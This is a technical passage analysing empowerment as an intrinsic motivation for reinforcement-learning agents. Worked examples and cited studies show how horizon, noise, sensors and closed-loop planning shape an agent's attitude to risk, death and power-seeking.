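The capacity of this channel is 1 bit. If the agent takes each action half the time, the four results are equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits. Each action has two equally likely results, so H(S | A) is 1 bit. The capacity would also be 1 bit if the two actions paid 50 and 51 for certain, or if the worst result were a loss of a million instead of 0. The spread and size of the payoffs don't matter, because every payoff still reveals the action.

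Capacity does fall when the two actions can lead to the same outcomes. If both actions yield either 0 or 100, and one yields 100 in 89 per cent of cases while the other does so in 11 per cent, the capacity is half a bit, the same as for the faulty lamp.

Payoffs can still affect the agent's choice indirectly. If money buys tools, the state with 100 has more empowerment than the state with 0, so the agent scores it higher. If money buys nothing, the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

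Ji and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. In the worlds they construct, each of K skills leads to a different target, but all the targets lie within a distance ε of one point. The empowerment at the start is γ log₂ K bits, where γ is the discount factor. For any reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the skills' returns differ by at most 2γε. With 1,024 skills, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill changes its return by at most 0.018.

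The proof shows that empowerment and payoffs can diverge, but not that they usually do. Ji and colleagues also prove that, in finite worlds, more bits of empowerment guarantee a larger minimum benefit when rewards are drawn at random without favouring any state. The guarantee fails if the rewards depend on things the agent's skills don't control.

Active inference separates these two concerns. Its objective has one part for risk, which compares predicted with preferred outcomes, and another that Kiefer calls ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the agent will be about its observations. Empowerment has no risk part in this sense because it contains no preferred outcomes, but it does favour predictable results.

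A designer can add a direct charge for unpredictable results. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) discusses a variant that maximises

$$I(A;S)-(\zeta-1)\,H(S\mid A)$$

Setting ζ to 1 gives ordinary empowerment. With ζ = 2, the example with four payoffs scores 0 bits instead of 1, while two actions with certain results still score 1 bit. This agent penalises having several possible results per action, even when it can tell them all apart. The penalty doesn't depend on how much the payoffs differ, so it is the same for "0 or 100" as for "40 or 60".

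### A chance of death that the agent cannot influence

Suppose an agent can choose between K distinguishable outcomes, but with probability p it dies whatever it does, and its sensor registers the death. If it dies, the reading reveals nothing about its action. If it survives, the reading reveals the action completely. Since the chance of death is the same for every action, the mutual information is an average of these two cases:

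$$I(A;S)=p\cdot 0+(1-p)\,H(A)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{E}=(1-p)\log_2 K$$

This is the standard capacity of an erasure channel, in which some messages are lost and the receiver can tell which. Ji and colleagues' formula γ log₂ K has the same form. In their example, messages are lost without anything dying, because with probability 1 − γ the later reading is just the starting state, which reveals nothing about the skill.

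Empowerment therefore falls linearly as the hazard grows. With 64 outcomes, each extra percentage point of risk lowers it by 0.06 bits, whether the risk rises from 0 to 1 per cent or from 50 to 51. The score doesn't give extra weight to rare disasters, and there is no threshold above which the risk becomes unacceptable. Under the variant with ζ = 2, the first percentage point would lower the score by 0.14 bits.

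Harmless noise can reduce empowerment more than death does. The last column of the table replaces death with an accident that moves the agent to one of the 64 outcomes at random.

| Chance of the accident | Empowerment if it is death (bits) | Empowerment if it is a harmless random move (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1% | 5.94 | 5.86 |
| 10% | 5.40 | 4.95 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.06 |

A random move reduces empowerment more than death does because it goes unnoticed. If death has its own sensor reading, every other reading is still reliable evidence of the agent's action, whereas the possibility of an unnoticed random move makes every reading slightly doubtful. Death reduces empowerment more if it produces the same reading as an ordinary outcome. With two ordinary outcomes and a 10 per cent risk of death, the capacity is 0.90 bits if death has its own reading, and 0.76 bits if it looks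 like one of the two.

The straight line applies only to hazards that the agent can't influence. Suppose one button is safe, and the other either moves the agent to a different room or kills it. Every possible result reveals which button it pressed, so the capacity is 1 bit however likely the second button is to kill. The same thing happened at the fatal edge in the previous section, where death counted as one more outcome. The agent avoids the deadly button only because it also scores the states that each button leads to.

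### Betting its life for more options

Suppose an agent can either move for certain to a state from which it can reach 8 states, or flip a fair coin that either kills it or takes it to a state from which it can reach 64. The certain option gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. Death gives it 0 bits and the 64-state outcome gives it 6, so the gamble also averages 3 bits and the greedy agent is indifferent between the two options.

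The agent is risk-neutral when its options are measured in bits, but strongly risk-averse when they are counted as reachable states. A dead agent still has one possible future, so the gamble averages (1 + 64)/2 = 32.5 reachable states, yet the agent treats it as no better than a certain 8.

An empowerment maximiser discounts a gamble less when the spread between outcomes is small relative to their average. An even chance of 24 or 40 reachable states is worth about as much to the agent as a certain 31, one less than the average of 32. An even chance of 2 or 18 has the same spread but averages 10, and it is worth only as much as a certain 6.

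More generally, an agent with N reachable states accepts a chance p of death for a prize of N′ reachable states if

$$(1-p)\log_2 N'>\log_2 N,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N'>N^{1/(1-p)}$$

The table gives the prize at which an agent with 8 reachable states becomes indifferent.

| Chance of death | Prize (bits) | Prize (reachable states) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 6 | 64 |
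| 90% | 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 99% | 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

An investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of losing everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. An empowerment maximiser's possible loss is limited, because the number of reachable states never falls below one, and the logarithm of one is zero. Death is still the worst outcome for the agent, but it will risk death for a large enough gain in empowerment.

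In practice the world limits how much empowerment the agent can win. On the open grid from the first section, five-step empowerment is at most 5.93 bits. An agent with 3 bits there would accept at most a 49 per cent chance of death, an agent with 5.5 bits at most 7 per cent, and an agent already at the maximum would accept no risk. The agent is therefore more willing to gamble when it has fewer options.

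Other measures of options imply different limits. Turner and colleagues' measure of power, described earlier, gives N/(N + 1) to a state that leads to N permanent final states, if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. In the same gamble, the certain 8 is worth 0.89, death is worth 0.5, and no prize can be worth more than 1. The coin flip is therefore worth less than 0.75, so an agent that maximised power would refuse it however large the prize. It would never give up the certain 8 for a gamble with more than a 22 per cent chance of death.

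*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures a link between empowerment and power. It proposes a lower bound on power that depends on the highest of several random rewards, one for each state the agent can be sure of reaching at a given time. If rewards have a maximum, each further option adds less to this quantity, which can never exceed the maximum. A logarithm also grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always tempt an empowerment maximiser.

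*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes attitude to risk an explicit design choice. Its objective combines the power of many people, with separate choices about how to weigh power across people, across time and across uncertain outcomes. Across people, it requires that no gain to one person can make up for some losses to an equally powerful person, and its scale has an upper limit. If a designer used a scale like this for gambles, a large prize could no longer make up for a large chance of death.

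### Why average the bits?

The agent is risk-neutral in bits because its decision rule averages the empowerment of the possible next states. The definition of channel capacity doesn't imply that a certain 3 bits should be as good as an even chance of 6 bits or none. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call empowerment only a "pseudo-utility" because it is "not certainty-equivalent". They add that researchers almost always use it as a utility anyway, without noticeable harm.

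This is the closest thing to a published objection to the gamble calculation. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it means the agent's attitude to gambles is partly a convention, because a designer could just as well average the number of reachable states, as one of the rules in the previous section did. That agent would value the coin flip at 32.5 and take it over the certain 8. The lack of noticeable harm is weak evidence here, because in a deterministic world each action leads to a single next state and there is nothing to average.

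Averaging also assumes that the agent will know which state it ends up in. For example, two rooms might have the same two buttons and a lamp, but with the wiring crossed in one of them. Each room offers 1 bit of empowerment, so a coin flip between them averages 1 bit. If the agent can't tell which room it is in, either button is equally likely to produce either colour, so its empowerment is zero. In *Empowerment*, Salge and colleagues give the general rule that an agent that doesn't know its state never has more empowerment than the average for an agent that does.

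An agent that is unsure of its own model can be neutral about this ambiguity or drawn to it, depending on which of two methods it uses to calculate empowerment, but neither method makes it averse. For example, one lamp is known to be random, while another has wiring that is either normal or crossed, each with probability one half. For both lamps, the agent's best prediction is that either button will produce either colour equally often. If it calculates empowerment from these predictions, both lamps are worth 0 bits, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it instead calculates empowerment under each possible wiring and averages the results, as if it were about to find out which wiring is correct, the unknown lamp is worth 1 bit and the random one is still worth 0, so the agent prefers the unknown lamp.

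### Adding up empowerment over time

Under the summed rule, an agent that keeps 3 bits of empowerment forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a total of 300 bits. If it dies, it loses this total, which is large but finite.

If a gamble happens once and its result is permanent, summing over future steps doesn't change whether the agent accepts it. The ratio between prize and present value is the same at every step, so the discount factor cancels and the previous table still applies. Temporary prizes are much less attractive. An agent with 8 reachable states would accept a 10 per cent chance of death for a permanent increase to just over 10 states. If the increase lasts only ten steps, the agent would need about 90 states, and if it lasts one step, about 87 billion.

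Repeated hazards also count for more. Suppose the agent can live safely with e bits per step, or live with e′ bits in a place where it dies with probability h at every step. It chooses the dangerous place if

$$\frac{e'}{1-\gamma(1-h)}>\frac{e}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{e'}{e}>1+\frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma}$$

With a 1 per cent hazard per step and a safe alternative of 8 reachable states, the dangerous place must offer the following:

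| Discount factor | Reachable states needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 |
| 0.99 | about 63 |
| 0.999 | about 8 billion |

A patient agent is therefore much more careful about lasting dangers. Even so, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would move to a dangerous place with 64 reachable states, where its chance of surviving 500 steps is less than 1 per cent. This prediction, like those for the other gambles here, comes from the formulas, and none of the experiments described so far offered an agent such a choice.

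The sum also changes how death compares with harmless noise. The agent calculates each state's empowerment separately before adding up the scores. Within the horizon, it therefore counts how much uncertainty obscures the effects of its actions, while beyond the horizon it averages the scores of the states it may reach.

In each of two places, the agent can choose among 64 outcomes at each step. One place carries a 10 per cent risk of death per step, and the other a 10 per cent risk of a harmless random move. In the earlier table, the deadly place has a one-step score of 5.40 bits and the harmless one 4.95, so a greedy agent with a one-step horizon that can reach either place safely will choose the deadly one. Under the summed rule with a discount factor of 0.9, the deadly place is worth about 28 bits and the harmless one about 49, so the agent chooses the harmless one. The preference switches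 at a discount factor of about 0.48.

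## How do horizon, sensors and the ability to react change its caution?

The same empowerment maximiser can be timid or bold in the same world, depending on three choices its designer makes when defining empowerment: whether the imagined actions can depend on what happens along the way, how far ahead they extend, and which part of the world counts as their result. Some of the timidity comes from an error in the measure, and one way of correcting that error can make the agent too bold.

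### Plans that cannot react

The original form of empowerment is open-loop. It scores a state by the action sequences the agent could fix in advance and carry out without observing the results. Closed-loop empowerment scores the state by policies, which let the agent choose each action after observing what the previous one did. In a deterministic world the two are equal, because the agent can already predict everything it would see.

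*Reinforcement Learning* gives an example, with an ordinary reward, of what a planner loses when it can't observe the result of its first move. Going down at the first step leads to a certain 20 points. Going up leads to one of two places with equal probability. The planner then has two possible moves. One earns 30 points in the first place and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. A planner that fixes both moves in advance expects 15 points from going up, so it goes down. A planner that can see where it is after the first move goes up and always gets 30. Both planners are risk-neutral, although the first seems to prefer a sure thing.

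*Variational Intrinsic Control*, by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, describes a "dangerous" grid world in which empowerment has the same problem. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like a chessboard's. On one colour the only valid moves are left and right, and on the other they are up and down. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to a trap, from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Valid moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

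A failed move does no harm to an agent that notices it, but an agent that follows a fixed sequence doesn't notice failures, so after its first move it no longer knows which colour it is on. Suppose valid moves succeed 80 per cent of the time. The best fixed sequence is one that would be valid if every move worked, so each action after the first has a 20 per cent chance of being invalid. A sequence of six actions avoids the trap with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, and a sequence of 20 with probability 1.4 per cent. Since most long sequences end in the trap, the agent's choice among them has little effect on where it ends up.

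Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for horizons of one to six steps. The square scored low, and its score fell further as the horizon grew. The highest scores were in the corridor, so an open-loop empowerment maximiser would stay there.

An agent that observes its position always knows which moves are valid, so it can cross the square without falling into the trap. A longer horizon makes the square more attractive to this agent, but less attractive to one that can't react. If every move succeeds, six moves can take the agent to any of 16 cells and twelve moves to any of 49. Gregor and colleagues write that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the length of the behaviour. That is true of the number of reachable cells, but the number of bits still grows, only logarithmically.

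The evidence for the safe crossing is a picture of learned skills that end in different parts of the square. No count of falls is given. The picture shows the agent practising skills in the square, not deciding whether to leave the corridor, but the scores imply that it would prefer the square.

A second experiment, without traps, measures how much the open-loop version underestimates empowerment. The environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. Gregor and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm twice, once with everything between the first and last states hidden. The table gives the approximate number of states the agent could reliably reach.

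| World | Steps | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world the difference is between 2.2 and 5.5 bits. Both columns are learned estimates that may be too low, but noise alone is clearly enough to produce a large gap.

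### Is the agent in the corridor being prudent?

Whether the agent should avoid the square depends on whether it can observe and react as it goes. If a vehicle's operator had to send all its commands in one batch, the low open-loop score would be correct and keeping out of the square would be sensible. But empowerment maximisers normally take one action, look at the result and calculate again. Such an agent calculates its empowerment as if it could not react to what it sees, although it can, so it avoids a danger that it would not face. Gregor and colleagues compare this to crossing a city, which people do quite safely, although anyone who fixed every step in advance would almost certainly be run over. Gregor and colleagues conclude that open-loop sequences should not be used even to measure empowerment.

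The error can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent is in the square, where its closed-loop empowerment is 4 bits but its open-loop score is only 1 bit, and the corridor is worth 2 bits by either measure. It could try a jump that reaches the corridor six times in ten and otherwise kills it, so the jump is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits on average. A greedy agent that uses the open-loop score jumps, because 1.2 is more than 1, while one that uses the closed-loop score stays. An agent that underrates places like the square is reluctant to enter them and too eager to leave, which looks much more like the result of a faulty measure than prudence.

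Newer work still has this problem. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) measures empowerment without a simulator but still uses open-loop skills, and its stated main limitation is that these skills can restrict the method to short horizons. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) criticises a related mismatch in classical controllers, which estimate empowerment from imaginary actions centred on doing nothing and then choose their real actions by a separate calculation. The paper uses one distribution of actions for both.

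### Counting whole trajectories

Tiomkin and colleagues propose a closed-loop measure called process empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{PR}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_T} I(S_{T+1};\,S_1,\dots,S_T,A_0,\dots,A_T\mid s_0)$$

Each π is a rule that uses everything the agent has done and sensed since the start to choose the action at one step. The input to the channel is now the whole trajectory, including the sensor readings along the way, and the output is still the final reading. A modified Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by adjusting the rules for all the steps. This takes more computation than the open-loop version.

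The main test is a grid in which a three-cell bridge over fatal water joins a narrow strip of land to a large open area. On some steps, wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment is moderate on the strip, falls towards the middle of the bridge and rises again on the far side, so an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily from the strip to the open area, so the agent has a reason to cross. Without wind, the two measures have the same average over the grid. As the wind gets stronger, both averages fall and the gap between them widens.

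Crossing is dangerous even when the agent has a reason to do it. The scores rise in this way even when the wind interferes with 30 per cent of steps. If the bridge is one cell wide, two of the four neighbouring cells are water, so every step on it carries a 15 per cent risk of death, and an agent that crosses dies about four times in ten. Reacting can't prevent this, because by the time the agent notices a sideways push it is already in the water. Reacting helps only after a push along the bridge, when a blind agent would carry on with a plan that no longer fits its position. In the dangerous grid world, by contrast, it removed the danger completely. Tiomkin and colleagues give the scores for this world with the bridge, but no count of crossings or deaths.

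Two further experiments combine empowerment with a ready-made plan that works only under calm conditions. The agent controls its acceleration, and at each step it either follows the plan or takes the action that most increases its empowerment. In a hallway, the plan is to keep going right, which takes an agent in the middle row into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, the agent avoids the obstacle using either measure of empowerment. When random moves replace 20 per cent of steps, it avoids the obstacle only when using process empowerment.

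On a circular racetrack, where leaving the track is fatal, the plan directs the agent off the track at certain cells. With noise on 25 per cent of steps, open-loop empowerment gives the agent almost no protection, while process empowerment still protects it robustly. Some of the paths stop where no action raises the score. The results are drawn paths and average scores, without crash rates, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

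The definition also has a weakness that Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. Because the trajectory includes sensor readings, process empowerment counts the influence of noise on the final reading as well as the agent's influence, which can make a hazard attractive. Suppose an agent can choose between two cells at its second step, with no hazards. Its empowerment is 1 bit under either definition. If an accident at the first step kills it with probability one third, whatever it does, open-loop empowerment falls to 0.67 bits, as the formula for unavoidable hazards in the previous section predicts. Process empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because there are now three equally likely endings and the trajectory, which includes the accident, determines which one occurs. An agent that greedily maximises process empowerment would therefore prefer the place where it might die to the safe one.

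Other closed-loop measures avoid this. With the labelled skills of Ji and colleagues, the accident is independent of the label, so the deadly place scores 0.67 bits. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from an older closed-loop definition by Philippe Capdepuy, based on directed information. Directed information adds up how much information the agent's actions give about each new reading beyond what the earlier readings give. The accident adds nothing to that sum, so the score is again 0.67 bits.

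Tiomkin and colleagues describe a version of their measure that would leave out the influence of the readings, but they don't yet have an equally simple algorithm for it. In their bridge world, noise lowers the average score, so process empowerment doesn't favour noise in general. Still, some of its advantage over open-loop empowerment in their plots may come from counting noise as control.

### How far ahead the agent looks

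A longer horizon made the agent keep further away from a fatal edge on the endless grid described earlier, but it can have the opposite effect in a world with rooms and doors.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that high-empowerment states are central in a particular sense:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0)=\min_q\,\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here 𝒫(s₀) contains every distribution over future states that some policy could produce from s₀. We can think of q as a forecast of where the agent will be, made by someone who doesn't know its policy. The agent then picks the policy that makes the forecast as wrong as possible, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error in bits. Empowerment is this worst-case error for the best possible forecast. It is large when the agent's policies can produce many very different distributions.

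They also relate empowerment to the time it takes to reach a target. Suppose an agent has four skills, each of which always leads to a different place. If it picks skills at random and starts again after each attempt, it needs four attempts on average to reach a given place. With the right skill it needs one. The agent's empowerment is the difference between the logarithms of these numbers, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. A narrow passage can therefore have high empowerment, because going left or right there greatly changes how soon the agent reaches either side.

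Ji and colleagues calculated the scores on 8 × 8 grids with walls and narrow openings. Their definition samples the state at a random future time, on average one step ahead with a discount factor of 0.5 and 19 steps ahead with 0.95. At 0.5, the opening scored highest in one layout, but the middle of each side scored highest in another. At 0.95, the high scores followed the openings.

A simple example shows why. Two rooms of 5 × 5 cells are joined by a one-cell doorway in the middle of the wall between them, and the agent can stay put or move in four directions. The table gives the number of cells the agent can reach, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

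| Horizon | From the centre of a room | From the doorway | From a far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| 4 | 27 | 29 | 15 |
| 7 | 40 | 51 | 25 |
| 14 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

With a short horizon, the doorway scores lower than the centre of a room because it has walls on two sides. From four steps onwards it scores higher because it gives access to both rooms. Replacing the walls on either side of the doorway with fatal pits adds death as one more possible outcome, but doesn't change which place scores higher at any horizon in the table up to seven. An agent choosing between the two places waits in the middle of a room if it looks three steps ahead. With a horizon of four, it stands between the pits, which is safe as long as it never slips.

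The central state need not be in the physical centre either. In another of Ji and colleagues' grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens areas that the agent can't otherwise enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent first fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the grid. The middle is worth less without the key because the agent can reach fewer places from there.

Very long horizons create a different problem. At 14 steps, every cell in the two rooms scores the same. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes this flattening as a basic limitation of long horizons. In a closed region without noise, an agent with a long enough horizon can reach every safe cell from every other, so it has no reason to move away from a fatal edge. It still won't step over the edge, but it no longer keeps the distance it kept at shorter horizons.

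The paper's remedy is discounted empowerment, which adds up empowerment at many horizons and gives less weight to the longer ones. This removes the need to pick a single horizon, but someone must still choose the discount factor λ, and that choice affects where the agent stands. In the two rooms, discounted empowerment is higher at the centre of a room than in the doorway when λ is 0.99 or less.

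Turner and colleagues object in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that any fixed horizon is arbitrary, and that a state's empowerment can depend on whether the horizon is odd or even. For example, suppose a robot on a platform can enter one of two cabins, and its next step always takes it back to the platform. Its empowerment on the platform is 1 bit at every odd horizon and 0 bits at every even one, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. The random time in Ji and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it mixes odd and even steps.

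### What the agent counts

The sensor determines which results count towards empowerment, and it may also determine what the agent can react to. The SEE method from the second section separates these roles, so the designers can restrict which variables count while still giving the policies access to all of them.

In the Ant and AntSoccer tasks, the same robot went to the centre of the arena or to the ball, depending only on which variables counted towards its empowerment. If the ball lay beside a drop, a robot that counted only the ball's position would, unlike the one that went to the centre, have a reason to go there. Its own body would matter only as a means of moving the ball.

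A more detailed sensor doesn't increase an agent's empowerment unless the agent can control the extra detail. Gregor and colleagues trained an agent that saw pairs of handwritten digits. Its actions could change which two digits appeared, but chance determined the handwriting. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent learned to ignore the handwriting, and its estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states.

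Variables that the agent can control are more troublesome, which is why Ji and colleagues left health out of the count in Crafter. Suppose health did count and ran from 0 (death) to 9. If the agent could injure itself quickly but healed slowly, it could reach any of ten levels from full health, which is 3.32 bits, but only two levels from a health of 1, which is 1 bit. An empowerment maximiser would therefore look after its health. But its skills would include injuring itself by a chosen amount and even killing itself, and it would carry them out because randomly chosen skills control most of each Crafter episode.

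If the agent can heal quickly but has no reliable way to injure itself, the preference reverses and it would rather be badly hurt than healthy. From a health of 1 it can reach nine levels, which gives an empowerment of 3.17 bits, while at full health it can only stay where it is, which gives 0 bits.

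## When does an empowerment maximiser take risks or stop avoiding death?

An empowerment maximiser stops avoiding death when every future it can foresee scores zero, because death then scores no lower than survival. It takes risks when the states that give it the most control also leave little room for error, and when its model omits a danger. The clearest evidence for indifference to death comes from a simulated competition for food.

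### Three agents and one food supply

Guckelsberger and Polani (2014), in *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control*, gave three empowerment maximisers a shared stock of at most 12 units of food. Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and all three start in need. They take turns to either eat or idle. Eating uses 2 units and leaves the agent satisfied. If the agent idles, or tries to eat when fewer than 2 units remain, it drops from satisfied to in need, or from in need to dead. An agent can therefore survive by eating on every second turn.

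Each agent senses only its own condition and the size of the stock, so it has to guess how much the other two agents will eat before its next turn. Guckelsberger and Polani had the agents start by assuming either that their peers are greedy and eat on every turn, or that they are parsimonious and eat only as often as they must. The agent's model represents parsimonious peers as having a 50 per cent chance of eating on each turn. The agents slowly revise these assumptions when they prove wrong. They look between 1 and 10 turns ahead and follow the greedy rule.

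Scarcity is the fraction by which the food supply falls short of the 48 units that three greedy agents would eat in eight rounds. At a scarcity of 0, the stock grows by 6 units a round. At 0.25, it starts at 12 and grows by 3 a round. At 0.75, it starts at 12 and never grows.

Suppose first that scarcity is 0 and an agent assumes greedy peers. Each round adds 6 units and the peers take 4. The stock stays the same if the agent eats and rises by 2 if it idles, so the agent can raise the stock but never lower it. With a horizon of four turns, a satisfied agent can bring about eight outcomes from a stock of 2 (3 bits of empowerment), but only three from a stock of 12 (1.58 bits), where the stock stays full whatever it does. At horizons longer than one turn, the agent therefore eats whenever it can, which keeps the stock low. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking, because an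 agent that underestimates its peers' appetite could find too little food left.

Death contributes to the higher score. Three of the eight outcomes are deaths, and they count separately because the sensor still reports the stock after the agent dies.

At a scarcity of 0.25, the stock shrinks by 3 units a round if the agent eats and by 1 if it idles. The agent can't restore a high stock, so high stocks now offer more options than low ones. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-averse, because a wrong prediction does less harm when plenty of food is left. The label describes how the scores vary with the stock, and the agent doesn't always save. By a direct count of its options, a satisfied agent with a horizon of two and a stock of 11 still eats. Eating leads to a state with four possible outcomes, while idling leaves the agent in need, where it has fewer choices and only three possible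 outcomes.

"Risk" in this study means exposure to the agent's own prediction errors, not to gambles with known odds. Avoiding it resembles distrust of one's own model, but whether these agents keep a margin for error depends on how fast the food grows back, not on doubt about their predictions.

The assumption about peers changes the strategy as well.

| Scarcity | Agent assumes greedy peers | Agent assumes parsimonious peers |
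|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eats and keeps the stock low ("risk-seeking") | Nearly the same, but indifferent at high stocks |
| 0.25 | Scores high stocks above low ones ("risk-averse") | Eats when the stock is high and saves when it is low ("mixed") |
| 0.75 | Often indifferent between living and dying | With a horizon above three, eats only as often as necessary from the start |

Under the mixed strategy, agents with longer horizons start saving at higher stocks, because they foresee the shortage earlier.

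### When living and dying score the same

At a scarcity of 0.75, agents that assume greedy peers and look one turn ahead become indifferent between living and dying once the stock is below 7. Guckelsberger and Polani call the resulting behaviour suicidal.

Suppose an agent is in need and 6 units of food are left. If it eats, 4 units remain, and it expects its two peers to take them. It will then be satisfied but have no food in front of it, so eating and idling will have the same result on its next turn, and its empowerment will be zero. If it idles now, it dies, and its empowerment is also zero. The two actions tie, so the agent picks one arbitrarily.

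In this situation, the agent is indifferent between dying and living two more turns in which it can do nothing. An empowerment maximiser that dies loses only the empowerment it would otherwise have had, and this agent would have had none. Guckelsberger and Polani compare this to the psychologist Martin Seligman's concept of helplessness, in which an outcome doesn't depend on anything a person or animal does.

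The summed rule wouldn't help here, since a sum of zeros is zero. A small reward for each turn alive would break the tie, but the agent would no longer be acting on empowerment alone.

Indifference matters because the prediction behind it may be wrong. If one of the peers idles or dies, 2 units will be left and the agent could eat again. An agent that assumes parsimonious peers expects each of them to eat with a probability of one half, so it calculates a 75 per cent chance that at least 2 units will remain after its own meal. Eating therefore has a positive expected empowerment and idling still has none, so the agent eats. Noise usually lowers empowerment, but here uncertainty about the peers keeps the agent alive, because its actions matter in some of the futures it considers possible.

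Looking further ahead makes the problem worse. With greedy peers, a scarcity of 0.75 and a horizon of six, every state has zero empowerment, because the agent expects to be dead within six turns whatever it does. An agent in need therefore has no preference between eating and starving, even beside a full stock of 12. With parsimonious peers, the best state at the same horizon still has 0.64 bits of empowerment.

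Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that a long horizon can make the agent too pessimistic about the future, and suggest matching the horizon to the time the agent could survive. The agent doesn't know that time in advance, so the designer would have to estimate it, and an overestimate could remove the agent's reason to stay alive.

### Which assumption keeps them alive longer?

In their second experiment, Guckelsberger and Polani counted the survivors in 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each. They ran 50 simulations for every combination of 27 levels of scarcity, 8 horizons and the two assumptions about peers.

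After eight rounds, survival rates were almost the same under both assumptions. Survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47, where the food can't keep all three agents alive even if they eat as little as possible. But after four rounds, many more agents were alive at higher levels of scarcity if they had assumed their peers were parsimonious. At 0.75, all of these agents survived four rounds, even with a horizon of one. This is the best possible result, since each agent needs two meals in four rounds, and six meals use up exactly 12 units.

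The four-round comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Guckelsberger and Polani turned to it after the full simulations had shown little difference, arguing that surviving as long as possible is a more realistic goal than surviving all eight rounds. That is reasonable, but they could have chosen a different cut-off.

They also write that the strategies match what one would expect from rational individuals with a utility function designed for the task, but they didn't test such individuals. Reward-driven agents can also switch between gambling and playing safe when a budget limits them, as in the survival bandits, so we can't tell from this study which strategies are specific to empowerment. The obvious comparison would be an agent rewarded for each turn it stays alive. It would never be indifferent between eating and starving while it could still live another turn.

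### Why unstable states attract it

An empowerment maximiser can also expose itself to danger when it has plenty of options. In the pendulum example from the second section, the agent seeks the upright position because gravity amplifies small pushes there, but this also amplifies small mistakes.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) connects this behaviour to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast a small disturbance grows in a physical system. A positive exponent means that two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different states. The paper defines a version that counts only disturbances the agent can cause, and shows that it belongs to the same family of measures as empowerment. An agent that maximises any of these measures moves towards the states that are most sensitive to its actions.

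Like the agent of Jung and colleagues, their agent swung up a simulated pendulum and balanced it. Theirs had a motor limited to 1 newton metre of torque and a horizon of half a second. The agent took about 13 seconds at full power to bring the pendulum to the top, then needed only very small torques to keep it there. The same method balanced a pole on a moving cart, and also a double pendulum whose only motor was at the joint between its two arms.

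Whether random disturbances make the top less attractive depends on where they enter. Suppose the world multiplies the agent's push by a gain G before the result reaches the sensor. Let P be the power of the agent's pushes, W the power of random pushes that act at the same point, and V the power of the noise in the sensor. For a single push, empowerment is then

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{G^2P}{G^2W+V}\right)$$

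The gain amplifies the random pushes as much as the agent's own, but it doesn't affect the sensor noise. The table gives the empowerment in bits when P and V are both 1.

| Gain | No random pushes | Weak random pushes (W = 0.1) | Strong random pushes (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

Random pushes make an unstable state less attractive, but a higher gain never lowers the score. So in this simple model, an agent always at least slightly prefers the more unstable of two states, even if the random pushes are as strong as its own.

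Such a preference isn't necessarily reckless. In the cart experiment described earlier, the most unstable position was also the safest. A simulated pendulum can also fall without harm, since the agent can swing it up again. The preference becomes dangerous if a fall from the unstable state would be fatal and the agent could rest somewhere stable instead.

Suppose an agent has 2 bits of empowerment at rest and 3 bits while balancing above a drop, and that its motor has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step. A failure is harmless if the agent is resting but fatal if it is balancing. A greedy agent balances, although it will survive only about 100 steps on average. Under the summed rule, the agent rests if its discount factor is 0.99 and balances if it is 0.9.

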